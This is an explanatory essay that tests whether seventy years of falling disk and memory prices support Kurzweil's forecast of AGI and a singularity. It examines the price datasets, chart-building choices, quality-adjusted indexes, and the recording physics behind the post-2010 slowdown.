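# Do storage and computing cost trends since the 1950s show that technology is accelerating toward AGI?

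## What does the argument claim, and which steps does it rest on?

The price of computer storage has fallen by a factor of hundreds of millions since 1956, when IBM shipped the first commercial hard disk drive. Charts of this decline, such as Our World in Data's *The price of computer storage has fallen exponentially since the 1950s*, usually show a line falling for about seventy years. Some writers take the line as evidence that technology as a whole is accelerating and will soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They expect a singularity to follow, a supposed point at which technological or economic growth becomes far faster than ever before. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of this argument in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and his book *The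 Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### The price chart and how to read it

The chart begins with the Model 350, the storage unit of IBM's 305 RAMAC accounting computer. Movable heads read and wrote data magnetically on fifty 24-inch disks that turned on one spindle. According to the Computer History Museum's *1956*, the unit held 5 million characters (3.75 megabytes), weighed over a ton and leased for $750 a month.

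Its purchase price is less certain. IBM said in 2006 that the drive had cost $50,000, and the museum's catalogue entry, *RAMAC actuator and disk stack*, gives $45,000. In *More on First HDD IBM RAMAC*, Tom Gardner, a former disk-industry executive, prefers $34,500, a figure he takes from a 1961 survey of computers by the Ballistic Research Laboratories. He checks it against the rent. Early IBM drives sold for at most 55 times their monthly rental, and he puts the Model 350's rental at $650, so its price would have been at most $35,750. At $34,500, a megabyte cost $9,200.

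For the other end of the chart, Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* lists a 24-terabyte Seagate drive at $500 in January 2026. That is about $21 per terabyte, or 0.002 cents per megabyte. The price per megabyte fell by a factor of roughly 440 million between the two drives. Neither price is adjusted for inflation, so the real fall is even larger.

On an ordinary chart with the 1956 price at the top, prices from the last few decades would lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal height to equal ratios, so the drop from $10,000 to $1,000 takes up as much of the page as the drop from $10 to $1. An exponential trend, which changes by a constant percentage each year, then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster change.

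People often misread these charts in two ways. They can overlook changes that look small on a logarithmic scale. On a chart that runs from $10 billion a terabyte down to $10, a 46 percent price rise takes up less than a fiftieth of the height, though disk buyers certainly noticed it. People can also mistake a larger increase for faster growth. Kurzweil points out that the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, almost unnoticed by the public, and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later, when everybody noticed. The later increase is a thousand times taller on an ordinary chart, but both are the same height on a logarithmic chart because the growth rate was the same, fourfold in two years.

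A convenient measure of the slope is the halving time, the time in which the price of a fixed amount of storage or computing falls by half. If the price goes from P0 to P1 in t years, the halving time T is

T = t / log2(P0/P1)

The logarithm to base 2 counts how many halvings fit between the two prices. Suppose a quantity of storage costs $80 at the start and $10 six years later. The ratio is 8, which is three halvings, so the halving time is two years. For the two drives above, the formula gives nearly 29 halvings in just under 70 years, or about 2.4 years each. Using IBM's figure of $50,000 would barely change that result, so a dispute over the price of one old machine matters little for a trend this long. The result is an average between two endpoints, so it doesn't show whether the pace was steady in between.

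Many authors use the inverse ratio, price-performance, which is how much capacity or computing speed one dollar buys. Price-performance rises as price falls, and it doubles in the time the price takes to halve.

"Storage" on these charts covers several products. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, an interactive chart of the lowest price per gigabyte, has separate lines for four of them:

- Hard disks record data as magnetic marks on spinning platters and keep it when the power is off.
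- DRAM is the fast working memory of a computer. It consists of chips and loses its contents without power.
- NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, also consists of chips but keeps its contents without power.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that manufacturers mount beside an AI chip.

The industry that makes processors also makes DRAM and flash, using the same methods. Hard disks come from a different industry with different methods, and Kurzweil's argument from storage depends on that difference.

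### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law starts from a feedback loop in which an evolutionary process uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. He applies this to life as well as machines: the first cells took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand. His example in technology is the computer. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by the time of *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), his short restatement of the idea, they worked at computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design.

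The law's "returns" are the speed, cost-effectiveness or general power of whatever the process makes, and Kurzweil holds that they grow exponentially. He then adds a second, financial loop in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. He calls this "double" exponential growth. It is one kind of superexponential trend, which means that the yearly percentage growth rate rises and a line of price-performance on a logarithmic chart bends upward. He supports the claim with a chart of computing speed per dollar and a small mathematical model of the two loops.

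Kurzweil also estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of technological progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting the first decade as 20 years of progress and doubling that number each decade gives a similar total of 20,460 years. The estimate depends on the rate doubling, which Kurzweil supports with an interpretation of history, including how long the printing press and the web took to spread. He gives no unit for measuring progress in general, and he concedes in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* that this rate is harder to measure than the others.

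Exponential growth in the real world eventually stops. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil accepts this for any single method of making things, which he calls a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But as a paradigm matures, he argues, the pressure to replace it grows and research money moves to its successor, which is usually already in use somewhere. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then, transistors were selling well in portable radios. Kurzweil concludes that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. By the same reasoning, he expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional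 circuits to continue the exponential growth.

Kurzweil uses magnetic storage to test how general the exponential trend is. If only transistor chips had improved exponentially, a sceptic could attribute the trend to a peculiarity of transistors, which become cheaper and faster as they shrink. Disks improved through advances in mechanics and magnetism. In the Edge piece, Kurzweil says that storage rests on "a completely different set of applied physics" and yet "has very regularly doubled every year". *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart on page 76, *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar (Constant 2000 Dollars), Logarithmic Plot*, which he compiled from magazine advertisements, Seagate's product pages and a few collections of old prices. If different technologies follow the same kind of curve, the cause is probably something they share, and he proposes that it is the evolutionary character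 of technology.

This is a reasonable form of inference, and better than extrapolating from chips alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, a doubling every year fits at most part of the record of disk prices. It would have cut the price by a factor of about 9 × 10^20 between 1956 and 2026, but the actual factor has nine digits. Second, disks and chips depend on separate physics but have many of the same customers. They go into the same computers, so a boom in computers pays for research on both, and shared demand would explain the similarity of the two curves about as well as a law of evolution does.

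Kurzweil predicts AGI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalls predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would reach AGI and pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. He defines AGI strictly, as a computer that can do anything a human can do. The 2045 date comes from the 2005 book. Losey notes in a review, *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024), that the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates, although Kurzweil said in the radio interview that AGI would probably come before 2029.

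He is less consistent about what the later date means. The 2001 essay defines the singularity as technological change so rapid that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", though it adds that growth rates would stay finite. In 2024 he described it to Science Friday as the point at which people can extend their thinking from the brain into the cloud, and Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* also describes it as a merger of humanity and technology through brain–computer interfaces. Either such a merger or an explosion in growth could happen without the other.

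### The five steps

Between a chart of disk prices and a date for the singularity lie five separate claims:

1. Storage prices have fallen exponentially since the 1950s.
2. The fall will continue.
3. Storage stands for technology in general, and technology in general is speeding up.
4. Cheap hardware yields AGI.
5. AGI yields explosive growth.

The argument needs all five steps, and each can fail while the other four hold. If each step has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a one in three chance of holding. That limits what the chart can prove, but it is not an estimate of whether AGI will arrive, because AGI could come about in a way that doesn't depend on disk prices.

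The claim about the past looks the safest, but it requires prices to have fallen by a roughly constant percentage each year. A very large total fall isn't enough to show this, because prices could have fallen just as far by plunging for some decades and then levelling off. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* found a similar pattern in 2015, with prices falling tenfold every 4.6 years on average but hardly dropping since 2011.

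The argument needs a mechanism that will keep costs falling, because past declines don't guarantee future ones. Kurzweil expects the trend to continue because a new technological paradigm takes over when the old one reaches its limits. This succession can fail if the next technology is late, or if it works but costs too much. Prices can also rise temporarily during a long-term decline. TechRadar's *Where are all 28TB external hard drives* describes a Seagate model that sold for $390 in January 2025 and later had a retail price of $570, when shops had none left.

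The third step makes two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that storage is a fair sample of technology, though it may represent only the information technologies in which Kurzweil says his law "can be measured with remarkable precision". The second is that the growth rate itself is rising, which a steady exponential does not show. Kurzweil has described his main evidence both ways. In 2001 he wrote that his computing data curved upward on a logarithmic chart instead of forming a straight line. In the 2024 interview he called the price-performance of computing since 1939 "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said he based most of his predictions on it. A straight line may be enough for a hardware forecast, but he needs the upward curve to support a law under which the rate of progress keeps rising.

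The popular argument treats the step from hardware to AGI more crudely than Kurzweil, its source, does. Disks store data but don't compute, so the storage trend bears on AI only when combined with trends in computing power. Kurzweil doesn't think computing power alone is enough for AGI either. He calls hardware with the capacity of a human brain, by his own estimate of that capacity, "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he admits in the Edge piece that software improves much more slowly. He expected to close the gap by copying the brain's design, first from scans of frozen tissue and later, by about 2030, with robots the size of blood cells travelling through the capillaries of a living brain. Anyone who cites his hardware curve to support the 2029 date therefore needs a separate reason to think the software will be ready, whether through brain scanning or something else.

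For the last step, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, so that one year would be like a millennium for them. They would use the time to make themselves still more intelligent and faster. Once they were a million times faster, he argues, an hour would bring a century of progress. The arithmetic is right, since a million hours are about 114 years, but it applies only to the speed of thought. Economic growth also requires experiments, factories, materials and energy. If those remained slow or scarce, an economy with AGI could still grow at a modest rate.

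## How is a seventy-year storage price curve built?

Most long charts of storage prices trace back to lists that John C. McCallum kept on his website. McCallum was an associate professor of computing at the National University of Singapore from 1998 to 2001, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*. He collected past prices for disks and memory, added current ones until about 2024, and divided each price by the product's capacity. *Historic storage prices*, a 2017 post by the blogger jpluimers, links to McCallum's separate tables for disk drives (starting in 1955), memory (starting in 1957), and flash memory and solid-state drives (starting in 2003).

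McCallum describes his disk entries as "the lowest priced disk drives for which I found prices at the time" (quoted in Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives*, 2024). He found few early prices. Our World in Data has values for only ten of the years from 1956 to 1979, but for every year from 1980 to 2023, so the first third of the line is based on only a few machines.

### One dataset behind many charts

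Our World in Data takes all its disk prices from McCallum, as well as its series for memory, flash and solid-state drives. Stanford's interactive chart uses his disk and DRAM prices up to 2024 and another source after that. In *History of HDDs and Flash*, Maleval (2017) shared a Computerworld chart with storage professionals that credits McCallum and the market research firm IDC. AI Impacts calculated an average rate in 2015 from two charts, one of which uses mostly McCallum's data.

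Kurzweil's *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar* draws on a wider mix of price collections, including McCallum's disk table. Another source appears to be the web page *Historical Notes*, whose compiler also picked the lowest price per megabyte from retail advertisements. Most of the prices on that page are in Canadian dollars, and the cost per megabyte includes sales tax.

The same falling line on several websites is therefore roughly one body of evidence. Two comparisons with other data give it some outside support. In *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation* (2015), Byrne, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, compares McCallum's disk prices with a series by another researcher, Webb, but doesn't explain how Webb collected the prices. Between 1996 and 2010, the yearly rates of decline in the two series differ by about one percentage point. Between 1988 and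 1996, Webb's prices fall 48% a year and McCallum's fall 40%. If both series started at the same price, Webb's would be about a third of McCallum's after those eight years.

Bergal (2020) compared McCallum's memory prices with a dataset from the firm Objective Analysis. From 2010 onwards, prices fell by 15% a year in McCallum's data and by 12% in the other set. Disagreements of this size don't call the enormous long-run decline into question, but they make it hard to tell whether the pace changed by two or three percentage points in some decade.

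### Which price goes on the chart

A storage device can have a list price, a shop price, a contract price for large buyers and an average price across all units sold, and these can move differently. *Myths About IBM RAMAC, First HDD* (Gardner, StorageNewsletter, 2018) argues that today's retail prices are a poor measure of progress because they depend on how much stock dealers hold and how badly they need cash. Some dealers sell below cost. Most drives are sold inside computers and have no separate price. High-bandwidth memory is harder still to price, because manufacturers sell it only to makers of AI chips under confidential contracts. Stanford's figures for it are analysts' estimates.

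There is a practical reason to use the cheapest item, as McCallum does. In *DTACK REVISITED*, a computer owner described in 1995 how he typed one dealer's advertised disk prices into a program every Sunday. When he plotted them all, he got an "interesting but confusing graph". As a buyer, he wanted to know the lowest price per megabyte and which drive size offered it, so he plotted that.

The lowest price shows the best offer on the market, which is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show what people typically paid. The best offer per gigabyte is often on a large drive, which doesn't help someone who needs a small one. A single misprint or clearance sale can also set the minimum, and someone collecting prices from more shops will tend to find a lower one even if no shop has changed its prices. Stanford addresses part of this problem by filtering out pricing glitches and recording how many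 listings it found each month.

The source of its disk prices also changes in 2024. Before then, the line uses whatever prices McCallum found. Afterwards, it uses Keepa's price-tracking records for the cheapest new consumer drive sold by Amazon itself, from a fixed set of Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba product lines. The new rule reasonably excludes refurbished drives, drives for data centres and multi-packs, but a step in the line in 2024 could come from the change of rule as easily as from the market.

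Inflation makes a larger difference. Stanford's chart lets the reader switch between nominal dollars (the prices people paid at the time) and constant 2024 dollars. Our World in Data uses constant 2020 dollars, calculated with the US Consumer Price Index. According to Gardner, that index rose by a factor of 8.71 between 1957 and 2017, or about 3.7% a year. Adjusting for this inflation adds three halvings to the fall in storage prices over those sixty years. The adjustment matters most when prices are falling slowly. If a drive costs the same as it did last year and inflation is 4%, its real price has fallen by about 4%.

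Building the curve also requires deciding what counts as the same product. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) draws a single line from 1957 to 2023, although computers used magnetic cores, small rings threaded on wires, at the start of that period and now use chips. Stanford labels a similar line "DRAM", although it begins more than a decade before anyone sold a DRAM chip. Joining core and chip prices is appropriate for measuring what it costs to hold a bit in a computer's working memory, but not for measuring how fast one technology improved.

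The change from one technology to the next also looks smoother on the curve than it was. Rosanne Cole and five co-authors, reporting IBM's research in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1986), recall that semiconductor memory was expensive at first, although it took up a fiftieth of the space. A chart of lowest prices leaves out a new technology until it becomes cheaper than the old one. Part of the seemingly unbroken succession that Kurzweil's argument relies on therefore comes from how the chart is made.

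Stanford joins flash to the curve more roughly, using four approximate values for 2010 to 2016. It says no flash dataset is comparable to McCallum's disk and memory lists, although McCallum did record flash prices. Our World in Data's *Historical price of flash memory* (2024) lists them from 2003 to 2017, mostly for the cheapest USB sticks he could find. He stopped when solid-state drives became the better source.

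McCallum also kept floppy disk drives in his disk table because, although they cost more per megabyte than hard disks, the drives themselves were cheap enough for ordinary people to buy. Stanford leaves out the floppy drives and one array of several disks sold as a unit, which cost four to six times as much per gigabyte as single drives in the same months. At the average pace of the past seventy years, prices take five or six years to fall by that factor, so starting or ending a calculation on that array would noticeably change the rate of decline.

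The definition of a megabyte hardly affects the price curve. McCallum's memory table uses binary megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes, and his disk table uses decimal megabytes of 1,000,000 bytes. A binary gigabyte contains 1,024 binary megabytes, but Stanford multiplied his memory prices by 1,000 to convert them, so its older memory prices are about 2.4% too low, which equals about a month of the long-run decline.

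### A line that cannot rise

The research company HolonIQ published a chart of McCallum's data in October 2023 under the heading *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years*. The heading is wrong because the chart covers storage and memory, and because halved efficiency would mean that computers had got worse. According to the small print, the series gives, for each year, "the cheapest historical price recorded until that year".

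The curve is a running minimum, which means each year shows the lowest price recorded so far. Suppose the cheapest drive costs $30 per terabyte in the first year, then $20, $50, $25 and $15 in the next four. The running minimum is $30, $20, $20, $20 and $15. The price rose by 150% in the third year, but the curve stays flat at $20. A running minimum can't show a price rise, because each low stays in place until somebody sells for less. An erroneous low price also stays in place until then.

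Inflation can strengthen the effect. If the compiler takes the minimum before converting to constant dollars, the flat stretch becomes a gentle decline, because the same $20 is worth less each year. The chart would then show storage getting cheaper while shops were raising their prices.

HolonIQ's chart has the same subject, units and source as Our World in Data's, and the note may well have come from there. But Our World in Data's current description of its disk series mentions only the inflation adjustment and McCallum's choice of the cheapest drives, not a running minimum. A reader can check by looking for a year in which the line goes up, since a single rise would rule out a running minimum.

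McCallum's own tables list dated prices, so graphs of them can rise as well as fall. Jpluimers likes this because the deviations reveal "local phenomena". Some deviations are large. In 2026 TechSpot reported that memory prices had climbed back to 2007 levels, an increase that a running minimum would hide entirely.

### The IBM 350 as a worked example

The first point on the disk curve is the IBM 350, the drive of the RAMAC computer, and even its capacity takes some working out. IBM recorded each of its 5 million characters as eight bits, of which six held data, one served to detect errors and one was only a space between characters. The capacity in modern bytes of eight bits is therefore

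5,000,000 × 6/8 = 3,750,000 bytes, or 3.75 megabytes

Many accounts give 5 megabytes, as if each character were a modern byte, and others give 4.4, which counts the error-checking bit as data.

IBM first offered the drive only as part of a complete system that rented for $3,200 a month. Gardner's purchase price of $34,500 comes from a single customer, Boeing's plant in Wichita. In May 1958, IBM announced a second model that sold for $36,400, or 52 months' rent. At the same ratio of price to rent, the first model would have cost $33,800, which is close to Gardner's figure.

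The commonly repeated figures, $50,000 and 5 megabytes, give $10,000 per megabyte, not far from Gardner's $9,200, because the two mistakes nearly cancel.

For the other end Gardner uses Backblaze, a cloud backup company that buys hard disks in bulk and looks for the lowest cost per gigabyte. He considers it a fair match for IBM's business customers of 1957, who also bought direct and not from a shop. At the end of 2014 Backblaze was paying 3.75 cents per gigabyte. Since $9,200 per megabyte is $9.2 million per gigabyte, the price fell by a factor of

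9,200,000 / 0.0375 ≈ 245 million

The base-2 logarithm of 245 million is 27.9, so the price halved almost 28 times. Gardner counts from November 1957, when IBM shipped its first production units, so the period is 57.1 years and the halving time is 2.05 years.

To adjust for inflation, he multiplies the 1957 price by 8.71 and gets about $80,000 per megabyte in 2017 dollars. Backblaze's price is in 2014 dollars, which differ by only a few percent. With this adjustment, the price falls by a factor of about 2.1 billion, or 31 halvings, and the halving time drops to 1.84 years.

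The table sets these results beside those for the Seagate drive of January 2026.

| Comparison with the IBM 350 | Fall in price | Halvings | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze, end of 2014, nominal dollars | 245 million to 1 | 27.9 | 2.05 |
| Backblaze, end of 2014, inflation removed | 2.1 billion to 1 | 31.0 | 1.84 |
| Seagate drive, January 2026, nominal dollars | 440 million to 1 | 28.7 | 2.37 |

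One of Gardner's conclusions depends on how inflation is treated. He writes that disk price-performance improved by 45.4% a year, well above the 41.4% implied by Moore's law, which he takes as doubling every two years. His figure is in constant dollars. In nominal dollars the rate is about 40%, slightly below Moore's law. Both rates are valid, but anyone comparing a disk curve with another curve has to treat inflation the same way in both.

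The last row of the table shows that the price halved almost 28 times in the 57 years to the end of 2014, but less than once in the next eleven. This comparison is rough, because the 2026 figure is a shop price and followed a sharp rise. Still, the average calculated from the two endpoints, one halving every 2.37 years, doesn't fit either period.

### Correcting for quality

Price per gigabyte doesn't account for differences that matter to buyers, such as access speed. The IBM 350 took about 600 milliseconds on average to reach a piece of data, while the 3380, IBM's largest disk unit of 1984, took 16. A chart of price per megabyte doesn't show this nearly 40-fold improvement. Over the same period, the number of bits per square inch of disk grew 6,000-fold, so a chart of access speed would show much less dramatic progress than a chart of capacity.

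Price per gigabyte also leaves out reliability, though *Historical Notes* does include a column for the length of each drive's warranty. It leaves out the electricity that a drive uses over its life as well. Price per gigabyte understates progress if drives become faster and more dependable, and overstates it if the cheapest drive on sale is cheap because it is slow or fails early. Solid-state drives cost more per gigabyte than hard disks, but businesses have moved a growing share of their data to them because they respond faster. An average price across both kinds of drive could rise as buyers switched, even though every buyer was getting a better deal.

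Economists try to correct for such changes with a quality-adjusted price index. One way to build it is the hedonic method, a statistical regression that estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. In a simple form for disk drives it is

ln(price) = a + b × ln(capacity) + c × ln(speed) + d(year) + error

The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the prices of many drives. The term d(year) has a separate value for each year, and its change between years measures how much the price of a drive with fixed capacity and speed has moved. If c is 0.3, a drive twice as fast as another with the same capacity is worth 2^0.3 times as much, or 23% more. If the faster drive appears a year later at the old price, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 19%, though a chart of price per gigabyte would show no change.

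Government statisticians can apply the same idea to one product at a time. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, a regression on 685 computers values one improvement at $53.95. The agency subtracts that amount from the price change when the improved computer replaces the old one.

Cole and her co-authors applied the hedonic method to processors, printers, displays and disk drives sold between 1972 and 1984. For disks they used capacity and the following measure of speed, in kilobytes per second:

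speed = 2 / (seek time + rotation delay + 2 / transfer rate)

The 2s reflect the assumption that a computer reads two kilobytes at a time. The seek time is how long the head takes to reach the right track, and the rotation delay is how long the disk takes to bring the data round to the head. With a seek time of 16 milliseconds, a rotation delay of 8 milliseconds and a transfer rate of 3,000 kilobytes per second, the result is only about 80 kilobytes per second. Nearly all the time is spent waiting for the head and disk to move, so even an infinite transfer rate would barely improve the result.

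Cole and her co-authors also ran into a problem with any price index for computers. Manufacturers introduced better technology so often that the market never settled, and for a while drives with the same capacity and speed could sell at two prices, one for the old technology and one for the new. In 1977, the sample still included drives that stored 776 kilobytes per square inch, although drives about four times as dense were already on sale. They therefore added recording density to the regression as an indicator of how advanced each drive's technology was.

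In December 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis added a computer price index based on their work to the US national accounts. Mainly because of this change, it lowered its estimate of US inflation between 1982 and 1985 by 0.3 percentage points, to 3.8% a year.

The other common approach is the matched-model index. Statisticians measure how each product's price changes from one period to the next, then average those changes across products. Since they compare each product only with itself, a shift towards better and more expensive models isn't counted as a price increase. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport's *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* found that the average price of a personal computer fell by about 11% a year between 1989 and 1992, while a matched-model index fell much faster.

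Byrne built an index of this kind for large storage systems (those with at least three disks). IDC supplied quarterly revenue and shipments from 2002 to 2014 for 703 models, which he split by configuration into 1,564 distinct items. He divided each item's revenue by the terabytes shipped and weighted the price changes by revenue. His index fell by 27.8% a year, or fifty-fold over twelve years, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for the same class of products fell by 11.3% a year, or fourfold.

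Most of the gap probably comes from capacity, because manufacturers kept selling an item under the same name while putting more storage into it, on average 34% more each year. When Byrne recalculated his index using the price per machine instead of the price per terabyte, the index fell by only 5.7% a year. The official statisticians could adjust for extra capacity only when a manufacturer told them how much it charged for it. The Federal Reserve adopted Byrne's index for its measure of industrial production in 2015.

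Byrne's matched-model index misses the price drop when a new system arrives at a much lower price per terabyte than the old ones, because the new system has no earlier price to compare. Cole and her co-authors had worked around this problem thirty years earlier. The index captures the drop only if competition forces down the prices of the old systems too, which Byrne argues happens in this market. If old and new prices coexisted for a long time, as they had in the 1970s, the true decline was faster than 27.8%.

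His figures also allow a check on the simpler charts. Going by the rates he gives for McCallum's data, the price per gigabyte of the cheapest disk drives fell about 27% a year between 2003 and 2014, almost the same as the index for large systems. The products differ and the close match is partly luck, but the comparison supports McCallum's method. For disks in those years, dividing price by capacity captured most of the decline shown by the more elaborate index, while a price per machine would have missed nearly all of it.

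## How fast did storage become cheaper, and when did the pace change?

Storage has become cheaper in bursts. Disk prices fell fastest from about 1990 to 2010, when each halving took less than two years. Since then, each has taken more than four. The decline in memory chip prices slowed at about the same time. A single exponential fitted to all seventy years misses these changes and fits the most recent years worst.

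Most of the fall in disk prices came from areal density, the number of bits a disk stores per square inch. A drive needs platters, heads, a motor and electronics, and these cost roughly the same however many bits the platters hold. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn (2017), in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, a comparison of storage media by three IBM authors, put the link into a formula. If density grows by a fraction α each year and a square inch of disk costs the same as before, the price per bit falls each year by the fraction

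β = α / (1 + α)

If the cost per square inch stays constant, the price per bit halves each time storage density doubles. Density that doubles in a year (α = 1) therefore cuts the price by 50% that year, while density that grows 41% a year, doubling every two years, cuts it by 29% a year.

### Kryder's law and the burst behind it

IBM's first drive stored 2,000 bits per square inch, with 100 bits per inch along each track and 20 tracks per inch. By 2005 density had reached 100 billion bits per square inch, according to Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, a profile of Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. That is a 50-million-fold increase, or 25.6 doublings in 49 years, an average of one every 1.9 years. The profile's title became the name for the claim that disk density grows exponentially, at least as fast as Moore's law. The Register's *Kryder's law craps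 out* states the law as density more than doubling every two years.

By the profile's own figures, disk density grew more slowly than Moore's law over the long run and only matched it in its best fifteen years. The profile takes Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months and calls that "a snail's pace" beside the progress of disks, but the long-run average for disks was a doubling every 1.9 years, or 23 months. Between 1956 and 1990, density doubled every 2.2 years. In 1990, when Kryder's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University chose its first density target, disks held about 100 million bits per square inch. In 2005 Seagate began shipping drives with 110 billion, which works out to a doubling every 18 months over those fifteen years.

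Disks appear to have improved much faster than chips only for a few years around 2000. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, plotted the density of IBM's products and found growth of 25% a year, then 60%, then 100%. White, in *APS News* in 2001, also put the growth at over 100% a year and called it the highest rate in history. Growth then slowed to 39% a year from 2003 to 2011, according to Fontana and colleagues. The slowdown had already begun when the profile of Kryder, inspired by the earlier rapid growth, appeared.

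Density also grew unevenly in the decades before the burst. According to the Computer History Museum's *2014*, it rose about 50% a year from 1956 to 1971, when IBM's 3330 drive reached 780,000 bits per square inch, then only about 25% a year for two decades. Physics Today (1995) gives a similar, steady rate of 27% for the same slower period. Growth over the next ten years was much faster.

Prices followed density closely during the burst. By the formula above, density growth of 60% to 100% a year should cut the price per megabyte by 37% to 50% a year, and Grochowski and Halem found falls of that size. Over the previous fifteen years, drive prices had changed much less than capacity, so buyers were getting far more storage for similar money. Grochowski and Halem expected density to keep rising but wrote that its growth "must surely slow".

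### How engineers made the bits smaller

The head of an early disk drive was a coil of wire around a magnetic core. A current through the coil magnetised a small patch of the disk, and when that patch later passed under the head, its field induced a voltage in the coil. Raising density meant using smaller patches, which have weaker fields, so engineers had to make heads smaller or more sensitive, or move them closer to the disk.

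Thin-film heads achieved the first and last of these. According to the Computer History Museum's *1979*, IBM made them for its 3370 drive by depositing layers of nickel-iron, insulation and copper on a ceramic base and shaping them with photolithography, the method that prints circuits on chips. The head was small enough to fly 13 millionths of an inch above the disk, compared with 18 for its predecessor. Density doubled to 7.7 million bits per square inch. By 1987 IBM had increased the number of turns in the coil from 8 to 31 and, with other improvements, raised density to 35.9 million bits per square inch.

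This history weakens Kurzweil's use of disks as an independent test. From 1979, disk makers produced their most important component with methods taken from the chip industry. They still had to solve their own problems in mechanics and magnetism, but the two industries shared customers, and some of their progress had the same technical source.

The next step was to read data with a sensor made from materials whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, an effect called magnetoresistance. Such a sensor gives a much larger signal than a coil of the same size. According to the Computer History Museum's *1990*, IBM shipped the first disk drive with a magnetoresistive head that year, at a density of 107 million bits per square inch. The head used the new sensor only for reading and kept a coil for writing, so engineers could improve each part separately.

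Two stronger versions of the effect followed. Giant magnetoresistance, which Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg discovered in 1988, occurs in stacks of magnetic and non-magnetic layers a few atoms thick. IBM used it in a drive for personal computers in 1997, at 1 billion bits per square inch. Nine years from discovery to product is unusually fast for this industry. In 2004 Seagate introduced a head based on tunnelling magnetoresistance, in which electrons cross a thin insulating barrier between two magnetic layers, and reached 84 billion bits per square inch. By the Computer History Museum's figures, density rose 88% a year between the IBM and Seagate drives.

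Better sensors couldn't remove a limit in the disk itself. Each bit is a patch of many magnetic grains. A grain keeps its direction because reversing it takes energy, and the energy required is proportional to the grain's volume. Heat makes the atoms vibrate and occasionally supplies enough energy to flip a grain. The average time before this happens is

τ = τ0 × exp(KV / kT)

Here V is the volume of the grain, K is the energy per unit of volume that holds its direction in place, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and τ0 is about a billionth of a second. If KV is 40 times kT, a grain keeps its state for about seven years. If the grain's volume shrinks by a quarter, the ratio drops to 30 and the grain keeps its state for only about three hours, which is too short for a useful disk.

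Physicists call this the superparamagnetic limit. Fischetti explained in *Working Knowledge* that drive makers had reached it with their existing designs by 2006, when bits were about 30 nanometres across. The obvious remedy is a material with a higher K, but the head needs a stronger magnetic field to write on it.

Perpendicular recording roughly doubled the field available for writing by storing bits magnetised up or down through the disk's surface instead of along it, according to the Computer History Museum's *2005*. Shun-ichi Iwasaki of Tohoku University had championed the idea since the mid-1970s, but it reached the market only in 2005, when the older method was nearing its density limit. Toshiba's MK4007GAL, one of the first such drives, stored 133 billion bits per square inch, and the technique later raised density about tenfold. Perpendicular recording also had a thermal limit. When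 drives stored about 300 billion bits per square inch, the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* put that limit near 1 trillion and projected that density, growing 30% to 40% a year, would soon reach it.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) is the industry's method for exceeding that limit. The disk uses a material so resistant to magnetic change that the head can't normally write on it. A tiny laser briefly heats a spot to make it easier to magnetise, and the head writes before the spot cools and becomes stable again. Kryder's team at Seagate was already working on this in 2005. If it had been ready when perpendicular recording approached its limit, disk density might have kept growing at roughly the old rate.

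### The slowdown after about 2010

According to Fontana and colleagues, the density of the densest disks on sale rose 25% a year from 2008 to 2011, from 380 billion to 750 billion bits per square inch. It then rose only 8% a year, reaching 1,100 billion in 2016. The slowdown came just below the limit that physicists had predicted for perpendicular recording.

Prices in several datasets began to fall more slowly at about the same time. David Rosenthal, an engineer who writes about long-term data storage, uses the term "Kryder rate" for the yearly percentage fall in disk price per gigabyte. In 2014 he cited a graph by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, showing that disks cost about seven times what they would have if the pre-2010 Kryder rate had continued. The Register reported his conclusion that long-term storage would no longer be almost free. People had assumed that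 anyone who could afford to keep data for a few years could afford to keep it forever, because the cost of the later years would shrink to almost nothing.

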